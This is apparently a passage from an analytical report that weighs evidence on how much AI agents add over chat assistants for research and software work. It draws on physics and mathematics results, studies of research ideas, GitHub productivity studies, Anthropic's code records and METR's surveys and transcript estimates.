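Work that includes more of these steps takes many more actions. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from end to end. Astra, at its highest effort setting, averaged 194 tool calls (median 111), 1.7 hours and $27 per task. If a person carried out 111 calls by hand at two minutes each, they would take 3.7 hours.

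*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical physics paper using only text prompts. The work took two weeks instead of the year Schwartz considers usual, but this compares an agent with no AI. Although this was a theory paper, Claude went through more than 110 drafts and 40 hours of computing. A chat assistant could have written the same drafts, but Schwartz would have had to run all the calculations.

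The Harvard Gazette (2026) describes another physics project, in which ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. The four physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper. An agent would have saved them little of that week unless they had let it do the checking.

### Advice on what to try next

Research also involves many small judgements about what to do next. Anthropic tested its models on these judgements using records of its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. The researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed a model only the work before the detour and asked what the model would do next. Another copy of Claude, which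 could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The 64% is based on only 129 moments, so its margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. In the failed training run described earlier, such a moment would be just before the researcher lowered the learning rate, which didn't help. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

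The two results can be combined in a rough calculation. If a share $q$ of a researcher's decisions are mistakes like those in the first set, and the rest are like those in the second, the model gives the better suggestion in a share

$$0.64q+0.20(1-q)$$

of all decisions. This is above half only if $q$ is more than about 68%, and few researchers go wrong that often. The calculation is rough because the 20% is for several models together, and most real decisions probably lie somewhere between the two sets.

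Using Claude as the judge could also bias the results towards suggestions that resemble its own. The 20% result partly eases this concern, because a judge that always favoured Claude would not have chosen the researcher's move so often. But the judge had information about how the researcher's path ended, while it had to predict where the model's suggestion would have led.

This kind of help doesn't require an agent. The model read a record, ran nothing and made one suggestion, so a Level 1 restriction (text answers only) would still allow it. A researcher using a chat assistant would have to paste in the logs and think to ask, which people on a wrong track may not do. But the researcher could ignore bad suggestions, while an agent left to make every decision would act on its own suggestions even when a researcher had a better idea.

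### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas written by AI with ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing. Each researcher had ten days to write one proposal for a new way of prompting language models. The AI wrote proposals on the same topics, using the same template. Another model then rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide who had written them. The 79 researchers who rated the proposals judged the AI's ideas significantly more novel. The AI's ideas also seemed slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to be sure.

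The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a scaffold that searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Si and colleagues call this system an agent, but it mostly followed a fixed workflow and ran no experiments. Removing duplicates left only about 5% of the ideas, or roughly 200 per topic.

A highly rated proposal may not work when someone carries it out. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an AI idea or a human one from their preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiment but not the main method. New reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

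| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments, but their scores fell significantly more afterwards. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but with one average score per project, that lead could easily be due to chance.

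Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Once they saw results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs. Six of the AI ideas also called for people to evaluate the model's output, but the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the conclusion.

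The scaffold may have added to the fall by choosing ideas that looked good on paper. Si and colleagues found that scores before the experiment were mostly weakly related to scores afterwards, so even expert reviewers could not reliably pick the ideas worth trying.

An AI can therefore write research ideas without acting, but finding out which ones are good takes experiments. The 43 projects took people about 4,400 hours. With a chat assistant, researchers would still have to run every experiment, whereas an agent could try a rough version of each idea so that researchers could pursue only the few that worked. This could make agents valuable for generating ideas even if their first suggestions were no better than a chat assistant's.

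The study did not test such an agent. Its AI-generated ideas came from a 2024 model and were all about prompting, where experiments are fairly cheap to run. Only six of the 43 projects were about safety, four based on ideas from AI and two on ideas from people.

### What it took to find recent proofs

A proof is the clearest example of research that ends in an answer, because readers can check it without repeating the search that led to it. AI systems have recently solved well-known open problems, some in a single reply and others by running large groups of agents for days.

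Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes one of the simplest cases. Liam Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. He got the solution from a single prompt. The model used a known formula that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of problem. But its written proof was poor, and mathematicians had to work out what it meant and shorten it.

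A month later, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model was a general-purpose reasoning model without a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. Scientific American says the team simply "fed the conjecture" to it. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

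Other results took far more activity.

| Result | How AI found it |
|---|---|
| Erdős's problem on sets of whole numbers | One prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Unit-distance conjecture | A general-purpose reasoning model with no proof-search scaffold |
| A new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function | About 60 Claude agents working for a day and a half, after 650 earlier ideas failed |
| Singularity in the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity | Nearly 100 OpenAI agents working for about 50 hours |
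| Singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids with viscosity | About 10,000 OpenAI agents working for 88 hours |

Anthropic reports that the agents working on the zeta result ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and checked one another's work. They also ran thousands of numerical checks, which can show that an idea is wrong before anyone tries to prove it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much larger search. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and worked in groups that exchanged messages. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the problem. Once they had the Euler result, they moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others. GPT-6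 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the finished proof into Lean and checking it.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. At one minute per message, a person copying them from one chat window to another would have needed 45,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. A person could not realistically have replaced the scaffold for this method.

The problem may not have needed 10,000 agents. OpenAI does not report giving the same model the problem in a single prompt, and a different method might have needed much less computation. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars". By contrast, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that finding solutions to ten other long-standing problems took about $2,000 worth of tokens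 in total. The announcement doesn't say whether the model ran code while looking for them, so the low cost is not evidence that question-answering AI would have been enough.

The single-prompt successes are also a poor guide to how often a single prompt solves a problem. Price tried Erdős problems for fun, and OpenAI tested its model on a collection of them, but the failures got little attention. The mathematician Terence Tao said that people working on Price's problem had collectively taken a wrong turn at the first step, and that the problem was perhaps easier than expected. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that AI would probably keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Question-answering AI may be enough for problems that need one overlooked idea, while agents have a greater advantage on problems that take a long search with many dead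 ends.

### Which alignment tasks are like these

Without a trial that compares chat assistants with agents on alignment tasks, the table relies on the closest evidence from other fields.

| Alignment task | What question-answering AI can supply | What an agent would add |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Arguments, objections and some proofs | Long searches and computer-checked proofs |
| Experiment design | Proposals and advice on the next step | Trial runs that show which proposals work |
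| Critique | Comments on an argument, plan or paper | Rerunning the code to check the results |
| Literature review | Summaries of papers it remembers or that the user supplies | Finding and reading new papers |
| Training runs | Code, settings and explanations of errors | Starting, watching and repairing the runs |
| Interpretability experiments | Code and possible explanations | Running tests and choosing new ones from the results |

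Alignment theory most resembles the mathematical results when there is an exact statement to prove, such as a limit on how often a training method produces a dangerous model. Much of it is less exact. Researchers may disagree about what "deceptive" should mean before there is anything to prove, and an agent can't settle that by running code.

Critique also starts from existing text, so a chat assistant can do much of it. But *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. The ability to act would help an AI check technical validity, since it could rerun an analysis, but would help less with judging novelty.

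A literature review also ends in text, although finding the papers can take dozens of searches. The physics agents did nearly as well without the web, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the models had memorised much of the field's literature. Memorised literature would help less in alignment, where researchers often need work from the past few months that the model has never seen. A restriction could avoid most of this loss by allowing searching and reading but banning other actions.

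Designing an experiment is harder to separate from running it. A chat assistant can propose ten ways to test whether a model hides its intentions, but the studies of research ideas suggest that even experts would struggle to tell which tests are worth running. The more a design depends on trial runs, the more it resembles the training and interpretability work in the last two rows.

An agent helps with model training mainly between runs and when something goes wrong. A run that needs two days of computing takes two days with either kind of AI. But if it crashes at midnight, an agent can repair and restart it without waiting for the researcher.

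Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, often involves more experiments, and shorter ones. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of a model's 1,000 components make it refuse a request. A chat assistant can write a script that switches off each component in turn, and the researcher runs it once. If no single component matters, the next test might switch off pairs or replace a component's output with one from another request, depending on the first results. With a chat assistant, thirty such follow-ups would keep the researcher busy for days, but an agent could work through them overnight.

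## Output records from GitHub and from Anthropic

If agents let people get much more work done, their weekly output should rise. GitHub records output for millions of programmers, and Anthropic has published a record for its own engineers. Both records cover ordinary work, in which people choose their own tasks and tools. But nobody assigned the tools at random, and most of the work on GitHub isn't research.

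### Matching developers who adopt AI tools

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It covered three kinds of AI tools: autocomplete; interactive agents that a developer watches and steers, such as Claude Code; and autonomous agents that take a task and return finished code, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs remotely. The main measure was the number of commits, which are bundles of related code changes that a developer saves together with a short description.

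People often try a new tool just as they start a busy spell of coding, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted any of the tools. They used the matched developer's activity from exactly one year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI may now be using it privately. They divided each person's weekly commits by that person's weekly average over the 11 weeks before adoption.

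For example, suppose an adopter goes from 5 commits a week to 11, while the match goes from 5 to 5.5. The adopter now makes 2.2 times as many commits as before and the match 1.1 times as many, so the estimated effect is the difference, 110% of the starting level.

Between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption, autocomplete had raised commits by 36% and interactive agents by 109%. Autonomous agents made additional commits equal to 34% of the developer's earlier number. These effects add up to the study's headline increases of 40% with autocomplete alone, 140% with interactive agents as well, and 180% with all three.

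The figures for these steps come from different groups of developers. The autocomplete figure comes from people who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete, and the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025. Taken at face value, the totals imply that a developer with every tool makes 2.8 times as many commits as one without AI, and about twice as many as one with autocomplete alone.

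This twofold gap is between agents and autocomplete, not chat assistants. Demirer and colleagues left chat assistants out because people use them on many platforms and for much besides coding. Chat assistants can explain an error or suggest what to try next, which autocomplete can't, so the gap between them and agents may well be smaller. The baseline for the 109% is less clear, because it is whatever each developer was using before adopting an agent in 2025, which for many probably included a chat assistant.

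The averages also give people who code occasionally as much weight as people who code all day. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had been making about two a month, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had been making about 21 a week. For the most active quarter, autocomplete added 21% and autonomous agents 7%, so developers using all the tools made about 1.6 times as many commits as they would with autocomplete alone. This ratio is probably a better guide than the averages for engineers and researchers who code for a living.

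Better models account for part of even this smaller gap, since autocomplete in 2022 ran on a much older model than the agents of 2025. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits declined and levelled off over several months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that this rise came mainly from better models, not from people learning to use the tool.

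### From lines of code to releases

Commits are an early stage in making software, and the effects of AI are smaller at later stages. Developers usually combine several commits into a pull request, in which they ask others to review the changes and merge them into the project. Eventually they may publish a release, a numbered version for people to use.

| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents' own work |
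|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No separate estimate |

Added across the rows, the increases are 180% for commits, about 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Autonomous agents have no release figure because they can't publish releases themselves, and Demirer and colleagues could not isolate the releases that the agents' work had made possible.

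The increase in releases could be smaller than the increase in commits partly because the release figures include only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, about 12% of those who adopted agents. These developers are probably more active than average, and active developers gained less from AI. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even the most active quarter made 62% more commits, about three times the increase in releases.

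To check their method, Demirer and colleagues applied it to people who started using Docker, a tool without AI that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Docker's adopters made 23% more commits and 12% more releases. Some of that increase may come from Docker itself, so these figures are an upper limit on what a busy spell could contribute. Subtracting them from the figures for interactive agents leaves an increase of 86% in commits but only 8% in releases, and the margin of error on the 8% includes zero.

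More releases would not necessarily mean more value either. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps received no more ratings in total during their first three months than before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had no attention to spare for them. Many may be like the small tools in the earlier example of a researcher's week, which were worth building only once they took little effort to build.

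### Why more code need not mean more output

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model of a production chain. Each stage, from lines of code to releases, takes the output of the stage before and adds effort to it, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions. Where an agent does the work, its output is useful only after a person has reviewed it. If the agent produces $a$ changes and a person spends $h$ hours reviewing them at a rate of $\phi$ changes per hour, the useful output is

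$$\min(a,\ \phi h)$$

Someone who has two hours and can review five changes an hour ends up with ten usable changes, whether the agent wrote ten or a hundred.

The value of extra code depends on how well it can make up for a shortage of human effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity because a baker who is short of butter can often use margarine instead. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity of zero, so a factory that is short of frames gains nothing from extra wheels. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, and the limit is stronger the lower σ is.

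Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which is much nearer to wheels and frames than to butter and margarine. They used only the autocomplete figures, because autocomplete helps with writing code and with none of the later stages. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$ while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage is then multiplied by

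$$\left[\theta A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\theta)\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before it. It is estimated at 0.75, so for small increases, each 1% rise in one stage's output raises the next stage's output by about 0.75%.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting this into the formula gives a 54% increase in files, close to the actual 51%. Applying the formula again at each of the four remaining stages gives a 9% increase in releases, close to the actual 10%.

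Under the formula, even unlimited code would raise the number of files by at most 59% and releases by only about 9%, so a tool that only writes code could add little more. Interactive agents raised releases by more than this limit, which fits Demirer and colleagues' view that agents also help at later stages, for example by preparing changes for review.

The estimate of σ is much less certain than the commit counts. It comes from fitting two parameters to five results, assuming that every stage works the same way. The model also holds human effort at each stage fixed, but a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive.

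The figures for Docker, which writes no code, are a further problem. Its adopters changed 183% more lines and 68% more files, opened 22% more pull requests and published 12% more releases. This is close to the autocomplete pattern from which the elasticity comes. A shortage of human effort may therefore not explain all of the shrinkage from lines to releases. Part of it may arise because these counts rise by different amounts whenever people are busy.

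A script for one experiment may never need a pull request or a release, so an agent's code can be useful sooner in research than in a product. But somebody still has to judge the result. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some of the bottlenecks in software are technical and mechanical tasks that AI does badly. Better models should ease those bottlenecks, but they may not do as much for a researcher who has time to interpret only three of ten finished experiments.

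### Projects that already had AI tools

The effect of agents on people who already use AI is closer to the choice facing alignment researchers. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, studied this effect across whole GitHub projects. They dated a project's adoption of an agent to the month of its first agent-written pull request, then compared its later progress with that of similar projects that never adopted an agent or had not yet done so. They separated projects with no earlier sign of AI use from those whose files showed that someone had already used an AI code editor.

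| Average change after adopting an agent | No earlier sign of AI (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity of the code | +35% | +43% |

Projects new to AI sped up a lot, while those that already used an AI editor hardly sped up. Commits in the projects with an AI editor rose by 3% overall, with a margin of error of roughly −14% to +23%, so a modest gain is possible, but one as large as 36% is unlikely. Their commits rose by 16% to 28% in the first three months but had fallen below the expected level by the sixth. Most projects adopted agents between May and July 2025 and the data end in November, so the sixth-month figures cover only early adopters.

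The earlier tools may have included agents as well as copilots, so this result may not be evidence that agents add little for people who already have a copilot. Agarwal and colleagues identified the earlier tools by looking for settings files from GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf, all of which can run agents. Some of these projects may already have used an agent inside the editor before they received a pull request from an autonomous one. In that case, the 3% would measure a change from one kind of agent to another.

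The two groups also differed in size. The typical project with an AI editor had 740 pull requests, compared with 122 for the typical project new to AI. Large projects usually review changes more carefully, so they may have merged an agent's work more slowly whatever tools they had used before. Contributors to a project without the settings files may still have pasted code from a chat assistant, which leaves no trace.

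The effects on quality were similar in both groups. The complexity score, which measures how hard a program's logic is to follow, rose by more than a third even after adjusting for the amount of code. In the group with AI editors, the increase in warnings could be due to chance, and complexity was already unusually high two months before adoption, so agents may not have caused all of the rise in complexity. Complexity, like the style faults in METR's trial, matters less in a script for a single experiment.

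### Organisations that already used Cursor

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied a change with a clearer starting point, Cursor's switch to an agent as its default mode. Cursor had released the agent in November 2024. According to Schulz, in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, organisations that already used Cursor merged 39% more pull requests after the switch, relative to the trend in organisations that did not use it. Cursor had included a chat assistant and autocomplete since 2023, so these organisations were moving from a copilot to an agent. Of the records from GitHub and company codebases, this comes closest to isolating the productivity gap between copilots and agents.

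The extra pull requests seem to have been real work. The average number of lines and files in each stayed about the same, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. They also did not undo merged changes significantly more often, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* gives the period for undone changes as six months, which is long enough for many faults to appear but too short to show the harm from complexity that builds up slowly.

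The full study used data on 86,665 developers in 1,000 organisations, but the 39% comes from only 24 organisations with Cursor and 8 without. It may be too high an estimate of what the agent added, because better models could also have contributed. Any new model that Cursor added during the period would have improved its chat assistant too, and the 8 comparison organisations would not have had it through Cursor. But the estimate averages over everyone in the organisation, including people who seldom used the agent, which may make it too low. Schulz is Cursor's president, though Sarkar's university post is independent of the company.

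About 61% of the conversations in a sample of 1,000 users began with a request to write code, and most of the rest began with a request for an explanation or a plan. The examples in LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) include restructuring large files, adding documentation and running tests. Teams often put off such work, so the increase in value may be smaller than 39%.

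### Code merged per engineer at Anthropic

Anthropic's record of its own engineers' output comes closest to a before-and-after measurement of an AI laboratory moving from chat assistants to agents. The number of lines of code each engineer merged into the company's codebase per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It started to climb in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

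Claude wrote nearly all of the additional code. Its share of merged code rose from the low single digits, in percent, before Claude Code came out in February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026. An engineer now merges eight lines for every one merged in 2024, and Claude writes at least 6.4 of those eight.

Anthropic's staff had early chatbots from 2023 and used them to write short pieces of code, but the amount of code per engineer did not visibly grow. With agents, it rose eightfold. This contrast may overstate the advantage of agents over chat assistants, because explaining an error or discussing a design can save an engineer time without adding any lines. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 also ran on far weaker models than the agents of 2026. Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, two years later, could complete tasks that take a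 person 12 hours.

Better models and the ability to act also depend on each other. An agent running a 2024 model would often have gone wrong after a few steps, and a chat assistant running a 2026 model can write a whole program in one reply. The table uses invented numbers for the two combinations that Anthropic never measured.

| Code merged per engineer, with 2024 as 1 | Chat assistant | Agent |
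|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 1 (measured) | 1.3 (invented) |
| 2026 model | 2.5 (invented) | 8 (measured) |

With these numbers, engineers who went back to chat would merge 2.5 units of code instead of 8, a gap of 3.2x between agents and chat assistants. The gap would be 8x only if today's best models were no more useful in a chat window than those of 2024, which is hard to believe.

The number of lines is also a poor measure of work done. Anthropic describes the eightfold rise as "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality, and its research staff put their own gain at about half that. On GitHub, developers who adopted interactive agents changed 8.4 times as many lines as before, but made 2.1 times as many commits and opened 1.7 times as many pull requests. If code at Anthropic has become longer in the same way, eight times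 as many lines could mean about twice as many finished changes. Sarkar's finding that pull requests did not grow longer is evidence against this, although it concerns an earlier agent. Anthropic says that it doesn't reward people for how much code they write, so staff have no direct reason to pad it.

The engineers and their tasks have changed too. People who joined after 2024 may do different jobs from earlier staff, and a simple average can't separate this from the effect of AI. Some of the new code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. The time saved on such work overstates the value gained, as with METR's "Cadillac tasks".

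Checking all this code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as Demirer and colleagues' model would predict. The company now has Claude review every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. Such a reviewer may not need to be an agent, since it could read a change and reply with comments. If so, a laboratory limited to non-agentic AI could keep some of the benefit, though it would have much less AI-written code to review.

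Counting lines can also hide an agent's most useful work, because a fix that changes a single setting adds almost nothing to the number of lines merged. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another on the running jobs, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect.

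## Workers' own estimates and estimates from transcripts

Output records don't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. Researchers have estimated this by asking the people who did the work or by having a model estimate it from transcripts. These methods cost less than a trial and don't require anyone to work without AI, but nobody can check the estimates against a measured time.

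### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. Of these, 200 were researchers, academics or PhD students, and most of the others were software engineers, founders or managers. Half of the 349 regularly used Claude Code.

METR asked people three questions about value uplift: how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's; how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median value uplift was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question, and the median speed uplift was 3x. METR had expected speed uplift to be higher than value uplift, and was surprised that the difference was not larger.

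The disagreement among the value questions is more of a problem. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say they would have produced half the value. But the answers to these two questions were noticeably inconsistent, so the result depends partly on the wording.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who responded much more often, reported the smallest value gains of any group. They knew that developers in METR's early-2025 trial had overestimated AI's help. METR weakly favors the view that knowing this made their estimates more accurate, but the staff may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their kind of work.

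Some of the highest answers were probably wrong. Seven people reported an uplift of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR found public output from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

People who used Claude Code or Codex reported larger value gains than others. But they may code more, or have chosen agents because AI already suited their work, so the difference doesn't measure what agents add.

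### Estimates by Anthropic's staff

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI, so the answers should leave out most "Cadillac tasks". Anthropic finds the estimate plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition, and developers tend to overestimate their gains.

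The 4x estimate is closer to METR's results than it looks. It measures output, so METR's 3x for speed is a better comparison than its 1.4x to 2x for value. Anthropic's staff also had a stronger model than most of METR's respondents could use at the time.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic did not explain what the 4x means. On one reading, AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers that very unlikely and guesses, with low confidence, that the figure in this sense is about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. Both figures could be right if the 4x applies only to some tasks. Someone who codes for half the week, does it four times as fast and gets no help with anything else has an overall uplift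 of only 1.6x.

Faster people don't speed up research by the same amount either, because experiments also need computing power. The essay's rough model is

$$\text{research progress}\ \propto\ L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is how fast people work and $C$ is the computing power for experiments. If $L$ rises fourfold and $C$ stays the same, research goes about 2.1 times as fast. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that the uplift its staff reported made overall progress in AI capabilities less than twice as fast. It still held a similar view in August, when its Risk Report described its AI research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Alignment experiments on small models may need less computing power, in which case faster work by people would speed them up more.

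Anthropic's earlier surveys were weaker. METR (2026) criticised the company for relying on one in its February risk report, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes a poll of 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5x. Without the highest estimate, the mean would have been about 2.2x.

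### Estimates from transcripts

A transcript of an agent session contains the person's messages, the agent's actions and the changes to the code. METR used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, produced by seven of its technical staff, to estimate how much time the agent had saved them. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o shortens each transcript by summarising what the agent did, but keeps the code changes.
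2. GPT-5 reads the shortened transcript and works out which requests succeeded. It ignores failed and abandoned work, and time spent setting up the agent.
3. GPT-5 estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have taken to produce the successful work without AI.
4. METR adds up these estimates for each day and divides them by the time the person spent working with Claude Code that day, using the ten-minute windows described earlier.

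In the most extreme case, someone sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. GPT-5 estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes (about 13 hours) by hand. Under METR's counting rule, the person spent about four minutes on it, so the time-savings factor was 196x. Few people would have spent 13 hours on this evaluation, so it was probably a "Cadillac task".

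Over the whole month, the factor ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven staff. METR calls this a "soft upper bound" on how much AI raised their productivity, partly because GPT-5 probably overestimated how long the work would have taken without AI. When METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 made by people, they were usually within a factor of two or three but mostly too high. Several staff also estimated their own daily speedup, and every answer was below the figure from the transcripts.

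Another reason is that some of the work was optional. One person looked back at eight pull requests and judged that they would not have done three and a half of them without AI. These accounted for about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with a 4x speedup from AI and four hours in meetings, which AI does not shorten. Without AI, the same work would take 20 hours instead of eight, so the overall speedup is 2.5x. The transcript estimate is only a "soft" upper bound on the overall speedup because someone who gained even more from AI outside Claude Code could exceed it.

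### Running several agents at once

The staff who ran more agents at the same time tended to have higher factors.

| Person | Average number of main agents running at once | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Time-savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6x |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3x |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1x |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2x |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3x |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9x |
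| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1x |

Person A writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, so an agent can sometimes run for one to three hours or more without help. Meanwhile, they start other agents, and often have more than ten terminal windows open.

The gain comes from using time that the person would otherwise spend waiting. If a task needs $h$ minutes of a person's attention and the agent works alone for $w$ minutes, one person can keep up to

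$$\frac{h+w}{h}$$

such tasks going at once. In the invented example of the failed training run, the researcher spent 15 minutes on the task and the agent worked alone for 50, so the limit is about four. Suppose each repair would take two hours without AI. A researcher who does one repair at a time with an agent finishes it in 65 minutes, a speed uplift of 1.8x. With four agents at once, the researcher does eight hours' worth of repairs in roughly the same 65 minutes, an uplift of 7.4x.

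With a chat assistant, each repair took 60 minutes and kept the researcher busy throughout, so the uplift is 2x for either one repair or four. In this example, the chat assistant is slightly better than a single agent but far worse than four agents.

Real gains will be smaller, because switching between tasks takes effort and the agents may compete for the same computers. The advantage over chat also shrinks when experiments are long, because a chat user can start several and do other work while they run. Parallel agents help most with work made up of many short steps, where a chat user never gets a long enough break to start anything else.

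METR's data can't establish how much of the difference among the seven staff came from parallel work. If each person's factor is divided by their average number of agents, A still has 5.0 and G has 2.0, so other differences between them must matter too. The counting rule also exaggerates the effect of parallel work, because four quick messages count as forty minutes if sent in four separate windows but as only ten if sent to four agents in the same window. METR adds that the extra tasks people take on in parallel may be less valuable.

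### The Codex repository

Epoch AI adapted METR's method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each of 7,524 merged pull requests, and Epoch AI took the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each day on which any of 41 core contributors worked on the merged changes.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours' worth of unassisted work | At least 24 hours' worth |
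|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
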